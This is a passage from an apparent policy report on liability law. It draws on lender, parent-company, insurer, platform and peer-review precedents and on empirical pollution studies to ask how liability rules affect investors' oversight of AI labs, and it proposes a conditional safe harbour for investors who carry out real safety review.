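Economic theory does not settle which of these changes should matter more. Bellon describes a model by Rohan Pitchford in which making lenders liable increases pollution. In the model, lenders compete for business and a serious accident always bankrupts the borrower. Lenders that might have to pay for an accident charge more interest, so the borrower earns less if nothing goes wrong. After an accident, the borrower gets nothing whether or not lenders are liable. Lender liability therefore leaves the borrower with less to lose, and it takes less care.

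Other economists, including Shavell, found the opposite for lenders with enough bargaining power to dictate terms. Such a lender can reward a careful borrower with cheaper credit, and liability gives it a reason to do so. This holds only if the possible liability and the chance of an accident are not too large.

Bellon tested the two theories by comparing factories in the Eleventh Circuit with factories elsewhere in the country, before and after the 1996 Act. The Act should have had the largest effect in the Eleventh Circuit, because lenders there had faced the capacity-to-influence test. The data cover about 3,400 factories from 1992 to 1999, 250 of them in the Eleventh Circuit. They combine the EPA's records of each chemical with confidential census data.

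After the Act, factories in the Eleventh Circuit increased the pollution that could lead to Superfund liability by about 13% relative to the others. They were also about 2.5 percentage points more likely to break hazardous waste rules in a given year, against an average of roughly 12%. Production did not change measurably, so higher output does not explain the increase in pollution.

Bellon also found that the factories had cut back on equipment and processes that prevent pollution, though the size of the cut is uncertain. The 2021 draft reported a 37% fall in one measure of pollution prevention, while the abstract of a newer version, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), reports a 14.7% reduction in investment in such technologies. In the newer version, lenders that faced more liability also charged borrowers more, as Kravitch had predicted, and may have monitored them more closely by making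 shorter loans. Shorter loans give borrowers more reason to satisfy their lender because they must seek renewal sooner.

Two further results make it more likely that lenders were responsible. Air emissions, which Superfund does not cover, did not change. The rise in pollution was also larger at companies close to bankruptcy or deep in debt, where lenders have the most to lose and the most influence. An unrelated event in the South could explain the increase only if it had affected the same chemicals and companies.

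But the comparison depends on one group of three states. Bellon checked 12 measures of their taxes, economies and public finances and found no unusual change after 1996, which makes other causes less likely but cannot rule them all out. The EPA's regulation had also given lenders some protection from 1992 to 1994, in the middle of the period before the Act. Bellon inferred the lenders' monitoring from its apparent effects, without records of bankers visiting plants or reading waste reports.

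### Bestfoods and the environmental director

Two years after the Act, the Supreme Court gave parent companies a similar protection in Bestfoods. The case concerned a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, that belonged to a subsidiary of CPC International (later renamed Bestfoods) from 1965 to 1972. After a later owner went bankrupt, state officials found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste there. The trial judge held CPC liable, largely because CPC chose the subsidiary's directors and CPC executives held senior jobs at the subsidiary.

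The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning. It defined an operator as someone who manages or directs "operations specifically related to pollution", including decisions about environmental compliance (Cannon and Michaels, *US v. Bestfoods Postscript*, 2003). It also protected conduct "consistent with the parent's investor status", such as monitoring the subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget and setting general policies (opinion reprinted by FindLaw).

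The case against CPC continued because of the work of G.R.D. Williams, CPC's director of governmental and environmental affairs. He had no job at the subsidiary, so he could only have been acting for the parent. The trial judge had found that he took an active part in the plant's environmental matters and gave instructions on how to answer regulators. The Supreme Court thought this might amount to operating the plant and sent the case back. Honigman's *Federal Court Holds Parent Corporation Not Liable At Ott-Story Site* reports that the lower court then decided CPC was not liable.

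Williams's job was much like the one the engineers in the opening example wanted. CPC's finance staff could supervise the subsidiary's budget without much legal risk, but the work of Williams, its environmental specialist, gave the government its best remaining argument nine years after it sued. A parent company's lawyer could conclude from Bestfoods that the parent may monitor a plant but risks liability if it tells the plant's staff how to handle the waste.

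Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied what subsidiaries did after the 1998 Bestfoods ruling. Before the ruling, three federal circuits had held parents liable if they had the ability to control a polluting subsidiary, and four if they actually controlled it. The rest had required plaintiffs to pierce the corporate veil. Bestfoods gave parents new protection in the seven circuits that had used a control test but changed little in the others. Akey and Appel used EPA data from 1994 to 2003 on the plants of 6,953 parent companies, and mainly compared plants with the same parent in different parts of the country.

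In the five years after the ruling, plants in the seven circuits released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. Work on cleaner production processes fell by 15% to 17%, while output and employment did not measurably change. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, so a general change in those regions is unlikely to explain the result. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, whose parents were the most likely to have had to pay under the old rules.

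Stock market investors apparently valued the protection. Shares of parent companies with many plants in the affected circuits rose by about 1% relative to the others around the day the Court heard arguments. The shares did not rise again when the Court announced its decision, perhaps because the justices' questions had already made the result fairly clear.

The two studies are more convincing together than either is alone. Before 1996 the Ninth Circuit, which covers much of the West, was lenient towards lenders but strict towards parent companies. Factories there are therefore in Bellon's comparison group but are among those that Bestfoods affected, so a peculiarity of the region could not easily explain both results.

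### Protection without a reason to look

The two studies count against the view that liability mainly drives overseers away. If fear of liability had been keeping lenders out of their borrowers' waste management, the 1996 Act should have brought them in and pollution should have fallen, but it rose. The most likely explanation is that lenders who could no longer be liable for ignoring a problem put less effort into preventing it.

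A penalty for overseeing could still do harm. Kravitch had already allowed lenders to monitor, so the Act removed only part of the risk of getting involved, mostly the risk of making demands. It also removed nearly all the risk of having influence and doing nothing. The evidence therefore shows the effect of reducing both risks together, and the risk of doing nothing seems to have mattered more.

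Bestfoods is harder to interpret, because the Court protected passive parents but left active ones such as CPC open to suit. Pollution could have risen because parents worried less about an insolvent subsidiary's clean-up costs, or because they kept people like Williams away from the plants. Akey and Appel's results fit the first explanation somewhat better. The two researchers found fewer changes to equipment and production processes, but no decline in cheaper measures such as better maintenance schedules and record keeping. If parents had mainly withdrawn their environmental experts, those measures would probably have declined too.

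Like the investor in the worked example, a secured lender has its own money at risk, since contamination can make its collateral worthless. That risk was evidently not enough to keep pollution from rising, because neighbors and taxpayers bear much of the cost of contaminated land. Congress could have limited the exemption to lenders that inspected their borrowers' plants, but it also protected lenders that did not. A safe harbour for AI investors might include such a limit.

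The studies don't show that the stricter rules were better overall. Both measure pollution from plants that existed and can't account for factories that never opened because no bank would lend to them. In the 2021 draft, Bellon found that employment rose by about 2% after the Act, so the old rule may have reduced employment somewhat. But production did not measurably change, which suggests that lenders had not severely restricted credit to these companies.

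### How far a lab resembles a chemical plant

The largest difference is that AI investors can refuse power more easily. Akey and Appel counted a company as a parent only if it held at least half of the voting shares, and such a company cannot credibly claim that it cannot control its subsidiary. A secured lender can be less involved, but it needs conditions in its loan contract to protect its money. Both are in much the same position as the investor in the worked example that already held an oversight right and could not give it up. Amazon and Google, by contrast, could decline a safety veto at Anthropic without losing their shares. So the studies are better evidence about whether companies will use power they already have than about whether they will accept more of it.

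Microsoft's position at OpenAI is closer to a lender's. It would keep its commercial influence even if it refused a seat on a safety board, so a rule like the one in Fleet Factors would probably give it a reason to use that influence for safety. A small fund with 1% of a lab would have little influence, and its lawyers could easily keep that influence small.

Shareholders also have different incentives from lenders. A bank earns a fixed rate of interest however well the factory does, so it gains little from a risky plan that might double the factory's profits. A shareholder in a lab receives part of any such gain, so it is less likely than a bank to discourage risks out of self-interest, and more likely to relax its oversight if the law stops holding it responsible for them.

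Bargaining power also matters. Bellon's results were strongest for heavily indebted companies that could not easily borrow elsewhere. Anthropic has plenty of money and several rich backers, so an investor that demanded intrusive inspections might lose its place to one that did not. In that case, Pitchford's model could be closer to the truth, and liability would make capital more expensive without making the lab safer. A smaller lab that depended on one cloud partner for money and computing power would be more like the indebted companies in Bellon's study.

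The size of the possible damages is another reason for caution. Lenders could price the risk of a $30 million clean-up into a loan and still make a profit. The theory that liable lenders make borrowers safer assumes that the liability is not too large, but the disaster in the worked example would cost $20 billion. An investor that could not insure against such a loss or charge enough to cover it might not invest.

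An AI investor would also have a harder time knowing what to look for. The EPA publishes each plant's releases by chemical, in pounds, and a bank can hire an environmental auditor who has inspected many similar plants. There is no equally settled way to measure how close an AI lab is to a disaster. An investor could spend a lot on inspections without lowering the risk much. In that case, the effect Bellon found would be weaker for AI labs, even if investors responded to liability just as lenders did.

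Copying the 1996 Act would not protect most of these investors either. Its exemption covers people who lend to a "nonaffiliated person" or take a security interest from one, not people who buy shares. Even a loan from Google to Anthropic might not qualify, because a court could well decide that such a large shareholder is affiliated with the borrower.

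## Protecting those who inspect: past statutes and proposals for AI

When Congress protected lenders from Superfund liability in 1996, it didn't require them to inspect anything. Other lawmakers have responded to similar complaints from insurers that inspected workplaces, online services that moderated their forums and doctors who reviewed their colleagues. In each case, those who had been sued because they had looked for problems warned that others would stop looking. The resulting statutes differ mainly in whether they require any checking in exchange for protection, which would also be the main choice in writing a safe harbour for AI investors.

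### Insurers and the falling hoist

On March 19, 1957, a hoist at a courthouse construction site in Jacksonville, Florida, fell six floors with 19 workers aboard, killing seven. The contractor had added a worn, undersized pulley wheel, which wrecked the cable, and the emergency brake was too weak for the load. The contractor's insurer, American Mutual, had been sending a safety engineer to the site free of charge. A jury cleared the makers of the cable and the hoist but awarded $1,569,400 against the insurer. The Supreme Court of Illinois, applying Florida law, upheld the claim in *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope Corp* (1964).

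The engineer, H.D. McClain, had looked at the hoist on every visit after it went into service, but mostly from the ground. He knew that a proper inspection meant cleaning grease off the cable, feeling for broken wires and using a magnifying glass. American Mutual argued that it had no control over the contractor or the hoist. The court replied that control did not matter because American Mutual's duty came from its decision to inspect. The victims also did not have to prove that anyone had relied on McClain.

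Under the reasoning in Nelson, an investor that undertook to check a lab's safety tests and did so carelessly could be liable even if it had no power to stop a release. Accepting information about the lab while refusing a veto might therefore not protect the investor, although the copyright cases might suggest that it would.

Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts sets out the general rule for someone who provides services "which he should recognize as necessary for the protection of a third person", as quoted in the Kansas Court of Appeals' *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*. A careless inspector is liable for physical harm to that third person if the carelessness increased the risk, if the inspector had taken over a duty that the inspected company owed to the victim, or if someone relied on the inspection. In a separate opinion on the Tennessee Courts website, a judge notes that the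 vast majority of jurisdictions use section 324A for such claims.

Inspecting purely for one's own purposes usually creates no duty to others. The Illinois court contrasted American Mutual with an insurer that had visited a new customer once, to set the premium. American Mutual said that McClain's visits were the same kind, but it had advertised that its engineers helped customers "build safety into every job". An investor that reads test results only to value its shares would therefore be less likely to be held liable than one that reads the same results and announces that it is protecting the public.

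When insurers warned the court that they would cut back their inspections, it told them to take that argument to the legislature. *What Price Liability for Insurance Carriers Who Undertake Voluntary Safety Inspections?* (Boynton and Evans, 1968) describes a 1966 case in which a federal judge in Washington shared the insurers' concern. The judge feared that they would stop "even reserving the right to inspect", much as the lawyers in the opening example advised their client to do.

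At least some insurers chose a milder response. Boynton and Evans quote an industry official who explained in 1965 that insurers had changed their policies to state that an inspection was not an undertaking, for the customer or anyone else, to determine that a workplace was safe. An AI investor could easily put similar wording in its contract, but the wording might not protect it from liability. Self Funding Magazine (2013) reports that some courts ignore whether there was an undertaking and hold an insurer liable if the employer or a worker relied on its inspection.

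State legislatures gave insurers more reliable protection. According to the Iowa Supreme Court's *Clark v. Ins. Co* (2019), New Hampshire changed its law after a 1960 ruling against an insurer, and Iowa did so after a similar ruling in 1963. *Carroll v. Zurich Insurance Company* notes that Florida amended its statute after *Nelson*, and WorkCompWriter's *Illinois Safety Inspectors Are Immune from Tort Liability for Negligent Inspection* (2012) gives Illinois as another example.

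Some of these statutes also protect insurers that never inspect. Michigan's 1972 law, quoted in *Garrett v. International Insurance* (Michigan Court of Appeals, 1976), covers the "furnishing of, or failure to furnish" safety inspections. Agency Checklists quotes the same phrase from a Massachusetts statute. In those states, inspecting carries very little legal risk for an insurer, but still more than not inspecting, which carries none.

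Maine's version requires slightly more. Under the Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 14, §167. Insurance Inspections*, an insurer is immune only if it has told the customer so in writing, which warns the customer not to depend on the inspection. The immunity doesn't cover gross negligence, inspections promised in a service contract, or injuries the insurer negligently causes during the inspection. But an insurer that gives the notice and never sends an inspector is still immune.

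In Clark, workers at an Iowa wind-blade factory argued that such immunity was unconstitutional. They blamed chemicals at the plant for burns, rashes and breathing problems, and accused the employer's insurer of inspecting carelessly or not at all. They quoted an Alabama judge who had mocked the theory behind these laws as a promise by insurers to "be more careful" if nobody holds them responsible. They also argued that a state can require inspections if it wants them.

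The court upheld Michigan's statute. It reasoned that insurers facing liability might stop inspecting or raise their prices, though it offered no figures showing that they had done so in the 1960s. It also stressed that injured workers could still claim workers' compensation. Since the insurer pays those claims, it has a good reason to prevent accidents even when nobody can sue it for a bad inspection. An AI lab's investor doesn't pay the lab's victims, so a legislature that copied the statute would be relying entirely on the investor's concern for the value of its shares.

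### Prodigy, CompuServe and section 230

In 1991 a federal judge in New York compared the online service CompuServe to a library and ruled that it was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried, because it had not reviewed the newsletter and had no reason to know what was in it.

Prodigy, a competitor, was more careful and did worse. It promoted itself as a family service, screened messages for offensive words and appointed board leaders who could delete posts. In 1994 an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud on one of its bulletin boards, and the brokerage sued. A New York state judge decided in 1995 that Prodigy's control over content made it a publisher, as responsible for its users' posts as a newspaper is for the letters it prints. (The accusation was not far-fetched. Stratton's founder, Jordan Belfort, later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

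After the Prodigy decision, a service could reduce its legal risk by giving up moderation. Congress passed section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996 largely to reverse that decision. One provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Another forbids courts to treat a service as the publisher of what its users post, whether or not the service moderates or acts in good faith.

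The courts read that second provision broadly. Zeran v. America Online (1997) began after an unknown person posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. The advertisements listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and complained to America Online, which he said was slow to act. A federal appeals court held that the company was immune even after he told it about the posts. The court reasoned that if knowledge created liability, a service that searched for harmful posts would only collect evidence against itself.

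An investor's lawyers reasonably have the same worry about alarming test results. But the ruling also protected services that ignored complaints. In Doe v. GTE (2003), college athletes sued a company that hosted websites selling secret locker-room videos of them. Judge Frank Easterbrook observed that precautions cost money, so a service that is immune whether or not it takes them can be expected to do nothing.

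Large platforms moderate content mostly because advertisers and many users would leave if they didn't. A website that earns its money from harmful material has no such motive. Under a similar law, AI investors with a lot to lose from a disaster would probably still oversee the lab, while those that gained most from fast releases probably would not.

### Immunity that hospitals have to earn

Congress was more demanding when it protected doctors who review other doctors. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, turned down a partnership in the town's main clinic and opened his own practice. Doctors from the clinic later helped bring proceedings that threatened his right to work at the only hospital in town. He sued them under antitrust law and won about $2 million. An appeals court overturned the award, but the Supreme Court reinstated it in Patrick v. Burget (1988).

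While that case was under way, Congress passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986. It protects reviewers from damages only if they reasonably believed they were improving care, made a reasonable effort to find out the facts, gave the doctor a fair hearing, and reasonably believed the facts justified their decision. Courts presume reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise.

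The Act also makes ignorance a weaker defense for hospitals. They must report serious disciplinary action to a national database and check the database before they let a new doctor practice. If a hospital doesn't check and a patient later sues for malpractice, the court presumes the hospital knew what it would have found there.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google compete with the labs they fund, as the clinic's doctors competed with Patrick, so any of them could invent a safety problem to delay a rival's model. A safe harbour would need to require good faith, so that it did not protect such conduct. It would also have to cover more kinds of lawsuit than the 1986 Act, which mainly protects reviewers from suits by the doctors they discipline. A lab could sue an investor over a needless delay, and members of the public could sue the investor over a danger it missed.

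### Whom the AI proposals protect

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private organizations to write safety standards and audit labs once a year. Labs could choose whether to take part. If a certified lab's customer misused a model and hurt someone, the victim could not sue the lab in tort unless the lab had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The lab would remain liable for its own accidents, such as a model that escaped during testing.

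Labs might all pick the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license, and every lab that certifier had approved would then lose its protection. This gives careful labs a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But the commission might be reluctant to revoke a license, because doing so could expose several blameless companies to lawsuits.

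Ball would also accept weaker protection. It could end above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage, or courts could presume that a certified lab had been careful unless victims proved otherwise. Ball's earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, suggests protecting companies that follow industry best practices. It also argues that liability does little to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. If so, real investors may worry less about liability than the investor in the worked example, and a safe harbour would change their behavior less.

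Ball's plan protects labs but could leave an investor that inspects worse off. Victims who couldn't sue the lab would look for another defendant, and an investor whose engineers had reviewed the model could become the main target. Claims that depend on the lab's own wrongdoing might fail along with the claim against the lab, but a claim under section 324A would not, because it concerns the investor's own careless inspection.

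Recent bills also concentrate on developers. Early versions of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a private organization had certified their models. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress that year, would protect developers when doctors, lawyers and other professionals make mistakes with their products, provided the developers publish certain technical documents. Texas has passed a law, in force since January 2026, that gives a defence to companies that discover their own violations through testing. This makes looking for problems a little safer, although the defence applies to cases that the state's attorney general brings, not to private lawsuits.

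The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a federal body could certify AI labs' safety practices and offer labs a cap modeled on this one to persuade them to take part.

| Rule or proposal | Whom it protects | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's insurance law | The inspector | Nothing |
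| Maine's insurance law | The inspector | Give the customer written notice |
| Section 230, as courts read it | The online service | Nothing |
| The 1986 hospital act | The reviewers | Investigate reasonably and hold a fair hearing |
| Ball | The lab | Pass a private audit every year |
| RISE Act | The lab | Publish technical documents |
| Kierans and colleagues | The lab | Obtain certification |

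### Supervision as a condition of money and computing power

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more active role for investors. Each lab would accept an independent supervisor who could stop a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability or letting AI agents operate outside a secure test environment. The supervisor's authority would come from a contract until legislatures acted. Investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers would make supervision a condition of doing business with the lab.

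The proposal gives investors no legal protection, but they might not need much. An investor that insists on a supervisor has not undertaken to inspect anything itself, so a claim under section 324A would be weak. Time Warner, which made its investment in Veoh conditional on copyright filters, was not a defendant in the lawsuit against Veoh's other investors. A plaintiff could still argue that an investor had picked an incompetent supervisor, or had kept funding the lab after the supervisor warned of a problem.

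Rosenbacke and colleagues also think that doing nothing could become risky for investors. If someone has publicly named a danger and a pension fund's trustee ignores it, the trustee can't later plead ignorance. But the trustee owes a duty to the fund's members, not to people whom an AI model injures. That duty might influence a pension fund but would have little effect on Amazon.

As Rosenbacke and colleagues admit, contracts bind only those who agree to them. A lab facing a stop could withdraw from the agreement or move the work to another country. Anthropic could also easily find a less demanding investor. The condition would be more effective if Amazon, Google and Microsoft all imposed it, but an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer computing power could break antitrust law.

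Some proposals would have cloud providers check who their customers are. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) suggested that providers vet customers who buy enough computing power to train frontier models, much as banks vet theirs. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. These checks could reveal a secret training project, but Amazon would learn almost nothing new about Anthropic from them, and nothing about whether its next model was safe.

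American banks are a useful comparison because they must report suspicious transactions to the government and can be penalized if they choose not to look for them. A federal statute also protects them from lawsuits over those reports.

### Inspectors with no stake in the lab

Labs have started to let in outside evaluators, who have no investment to protect. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The four groups publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

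An evaluator of this kind doesn't build rival models or sell computing power to the lab, so merger authorities have little reason to object to its access. Its reports also reduce what an investor gains by staying ignorant. If METR publicly reports that a model failed a test, Amazon can hardly claim that it had no warning, so it has little to lose by asking for the details.

Evaluators also face liability, because Section 324A applies to anyone who undertakes a safety inspection. A judgment that Amazon could easily pay might force a nonprofit to close. Plaintiffs have little to gain by suing an organization with few assets, but the threat of a lawsuit could still make insurance expensive and good evaluators cautious. A safe harbour might therefore help evaluators such as METR more than it would help any investor.

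The evaluators' main weakness is that they can't stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare Anthropic's plan with bank supervision and find that it lacks pay that doesn't come from the supervised company, agreed steps for escalating from a question to an order, and the power to act. They propose paying evaluators from a pool funded by all the labs. They acknowledge that powers do little good if nobody uses them. Switzerland's financial regulator had been concerned about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

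An investor could give the evaluators' findings some of the force they lack by making its next payment depend on them. It would then have to read the reports and decide how to respond, so its lawyers would again want to know whether it could be liable for a wrong decision.

### A sample safe harbour

Suppose a statute cut the overseer's chance of liability in the worked example from 60% to 5%, the same as for an investor that declines the right to oversee. Oversight would then cost the investor $130 million: $100 million in expected losses on its stake, $10 million in expected damages and $20 million for inspectors. Declining would still cost $220 million, so the investor would accept the right.

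Investors with much smaller holdings would accept it too, because the safe harbour makes oversight worthwhile once an investor stands to lose $1 billion on its stake, instead of $12 billion.

The statute could protect every investor, as section 230 protects every online service, or only those that carry out a real review. The table compares the two versions for the investor in the worked example.

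| The investor's choice | No safe harbour | Protection for all | Protection for real oversight only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the right | $220 million | $220 million | $220 million |
| Takes the right and uses it | $240 million | $130 million | $130 million |
| Takes the right and leaves it unused | $440 million | $220 million | $440 million |

This investor oversees the lab under either version of the statute, because it has $10 billion of its own to protect. A cloud partner that owns no shares but already holds an oversight right would behave differently. If the statute protected everyone, using the right would cost the partner $30 million and ignoring it would cost $20 million, so it would not inspect. If the statute protected only real oversight, ignoring the right would cost $240 million, so the partner would inspect. It would also inspect with no safe harbour at all, so blanket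 protection would remove existing oversight. Something similar probably happened after 1996 at the factories in Bellon's study.

It is therefore worth attaching conditions to the protection. The reviewers would need enough skill, time and access to understand the lab's tests. The statute should define "enough" by what a good review requires rather than by what investors usually do, which may be very little. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which the court held that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, even though most tugboats had none.

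The investor would also have to put its objections in writing before the release. Each objection should identify the test that worried the reviewers and explain what would satisfy them. Otherwise an investor could protect itself in court by routinely objecting to every model, without giving the lab any useful information. If the lab disagreed, the investor would have to take the matter to a named executive, then to the board and then to an outside body, with a deadline at each step. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose this route for the supervisors in their scheme. An investor with the power to delay a release would have to use it or record why it had not.

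Finally, the safe harbour should exclude investors that pressed the lab to hurry, as the Raines allege OpenAI's investors did. The boundary would be hard to draw, because Google's revenue-linked payments to Anthropic reward early releases even if nobody asks for one. A workable rule might not penalise such terms by themselves, but withdraw protection from an investor that urged a release after learning that the safety tests were incomplete.

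Such a statute would extend something like the Ninth Circuit's good-faith defence in securities law, which rewards proper supervision, to tort claims and to investors without control. It should probably be federal, because tort law is mostly state law and a California safe harbour might not protect an investor sued in Florida.

An investor could still worry that a court would later find it had failed one of the conditions. An investor that stood to lose $10 billion in a disaster would accept the right even if it saw an 80% chance of losing the protection. One that stood to lose only $3 billion would refuse once that chance rose above about 18%. Vague conditions would therefore mostly deter investors with smaller stakes. Private bodies like Ball's certifiers could reduce this uncertainty by approving an investor's review process in advance.

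### Sham reviews, uncompensated victims and merger control

A conditional safe harbour gives investors and cloud partners a reason to fake compliance. For the cloud partner that already holds an oversight right but owns no shares, the total expected cost with a real review is $30 million, including damages. A token review that costs $2 million and prevents nothing would lower that total to $22 million if courts accepted it as real. But a partner that lost its protection would go back to a 60% chance of liability, so the token review stops being worthwhile if courts recognise it as a token in 4% of disasters.

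That is encouraging only if courts can tell the difference. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a lab may keep adding exceptions to an access agreement until they cover the parts that matter, and that a company may write down its objections only after making the decision. Requiring investors to file dated records with an outside body before each release would make both tricks harder.

A safe harbour could reduce victims' compensation, because only the investor in the worked example can pay them. Without a safe harbour, the investor declines to oversee, and outsiders can expect $400 million of harm and $20 million in damages. With one, the investor oversees, and expected harm falls to $200 million and expected damages to $10 million. Outsiders' expected uncompensated losses therefore fall from $380 million to $190 million.

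Victims are worse off under the safe harbour if the investor would have overseen the lab anyway. Without it, they would have faced the same $200 million of expected harm but received $120 million in damages, which is $110 million more than they receive with it. A legislature could limit this loss by excluding investors with the largest stakes, who have the most reason to oversee a lab without that protection.

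A statute could also cap damages instead of making liability less likely. Suppose an investor that met the conditions still had to pay in 60% of disasters, but never more than $2 billion. Oversight would cost it $132 million, almost the same as before. Victims would have a 60% chance of sharing $2 billion instead of a 5% chance of sharing $20 billion, which seems fairer to people who can't choose which disaster they are in. The cap would also appeal to a board that fears the worst case more than the average one. The share that reached victims would depend on who distributed the money. Ball reports that victims receive only about half of what American courts award in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

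A safe harbour from tort claims would not solve the problem of merger control, because Britain's Competition and Markets Authority could still treat a right to delay releases as material influence over a lab. Congress could protect investors from private antitrust damages, as the 1986 hospital act does for reviewers, but it can't bind a British regulator.

Investors could avoid much of this difficulty by paying for an independent evaluator and giving it the right to delay. Amazon and Google would not have to study the unreleased models of a company they compete with, and neither would have a veto over its products. They would also need less protection from section 324A, because the evaluator would do the inspecting. Ball makes a related point that labs may need an intermediary to share safety information without breaking antitrust law.

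## Charging investors whether or not they oversee: existing rules and proposals for AI

A safe harbour lowers an overseer's risk of liability towards a passive investor's. A legislature could also raise the passive investor's risk until refusing an oversight right no longer protects that investor. Some laws already do part of this. European competition law makes it hard for a controlling owner to avoid liability by arguing that it left the company alone, and a 2025 Massachusetts law can make an investor liable for keeping quiet about a fraud. Several scholars would go further, either for all companies or for AI labs in particular.

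### Owners that EU law presumes to be in charge

The European Commission can fine a parent company for its subsidiary's part in a cartel. In Akzo Nobel (2009), which concerned a cartel in an animal-feed additive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission only has to prove that the parent owned all of the subsidiary. The law then presumes that the parent exercised decisive influence over the subsidiary, and the parent must pay unless it can prove that the subsidiary acted independently. Akzo Nobel could not prove that, so it shared liability for a fine of €20.99 million. Constantine Cannon's *A Warning For Corporate Parents In The EU's Akzo Nobel Case* points out that American law starts from the opposite presumption, that a parent is separate from its subsidiaries and not liable for what they do.

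Goldman Sachs later tried to escape the presumption by arguing that it was only a financial investor. From July 2005 to January 2009, its private equity funds owned all or part of Prysmian, an Italian maker of power cables that belonged to a cartel. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Goldman Sachs Group v Commission* (2021) records that Goldman had only about a 33% interest in the funds, and outside investors had the rest. Because the funds also sold some of their Prysmian shares, Goldman's economic interest in the company was roughly 28% to 30% for most of the period before Prysmian went public in May 2007, slightly more than Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI.

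But Goldman controlled all the votes, and the Court held that this justified the presumption regardless of who owned the capital. Goldman remained liable with Prysmian for a fine of €37.3 million. It had argued that Prysmian's managers decided the company's commercial policy, but it produced no emails or minutes to confirm this. An owner can thus avoid the fine by staying out of the business, but only if it has records to show that it did.

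Lawyers responded to this case by telling investors to check the companies they control for cartels, because an investor that already has all the votes gains little by not exercising them. After Napster, by contrast, Ropes & Gray had warned funds about exercising control. Pinsent Masons quotes a lawyer warning that financial investors could be liable "even if they had no direct knowledge of the anti-competitive conduct". White & Case's *Buyer Beware! ECJ confirms investment companies are liable for competition violations* calls the judgment a "stark warning" to investors to make sure the companies they control obey competition law.

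The rule gives minority investors much less reason to monitor a company. After Prysmian's listing, Goldman no longer had all the votes, and by November 2007 its funds held only about 26% of the shares. The Commission therefore had to show that Goldman actually influenced the company. Its evidence included Goldman's power to appoint directors, its employees' seats on Prysmian's strategy committee and the monthly reports it received from Prysmian. An investor with a similar stake could conclude that it would reduce its risk of liability by not receiving such reports.

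Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so a presumption of this kind would cover them only if a legislature based it on the size of an investor's stake or on the lab's dependence on the investor's computing power.

### An investor that knows of a fraud and doesn't report it

The Massachusetts law followed a case about the supervision of therapists at South Bay, a chain of mental health clinics that the private equity firm H.I.G. Capital bought in 2012. South Bay earned much of its money from the state's Medicaid program, which pays for poorer people's health care. The program required qualified clinicians to supervise unlicensed therapists. In 2014 a senior clinician surveyed South Bay's supervisors and found that 70% of them had no license themselves. He sent his report to two H.I.G. employees in 2016 and told them it was still relevant.

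Christine Martino-Fleming, who trained South Bay's staff, sued on the government's behalf under federal and state laws against false claims for public money. H.I.G. replied that it had no part in submitting the claims. In May 2021 the court refused to dismiss the case against H.I.G. (Saris, 2021, *United States ex rel. Martino-Fleming v. South Bay Mental Health Centers*). H.I.G. employees held most of the seats on the board of South Bay's parent company, so a jury could find that H.I.G. "had the power to fix the regulatory violations" and did not. Reckless disregard for the truth would be enough, so the plaintiffs did not need to prove that H.I.G. was certain about the fraud.

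The case settled before reaching a jury. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Private Equity Firm and Former Mental Health Center Executives Pay $25 Million* (2021) announced in October that H.I.G. and two former South Bay executives would pay $25 million. That was more than six times the $4 million South Bay itself had paid in 2018, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, an advocacy group. South Bay later went bankrupt.

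H.I.G. had power over South Bay, but a new Massachusetts law can make investors liable without such power. Governor Maura Healey signed it in January 2025, and it took effect that April. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 5B*, an investor that knows a company has made a false claim must tell the state within 60 days of identifying it, or owe three times the state's losses plus a penalty of at least $5,500 for each violation. Arnold & Porter's *Investors Beware* (2025) notes that the state's law did not previously cover investors who merely knew of a violation. Gibson Dunn's *New Risks for Private Equity* calls the change a "dramatic expansion" of investors' potential liability.

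The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 5A* covers ordinary shareholders that own more than 10% of a company, directly or indirectly. It sets no minimum for investment funds, so even a fund with 1% may have to report. Legislators had health care in mind, but the wording covers any company that claims money from the state. If a lab sold Massachusetts a chatbot and knowingly billed the state for safety tests that nobody had run, a covered investor that found out would have to report the false billing.

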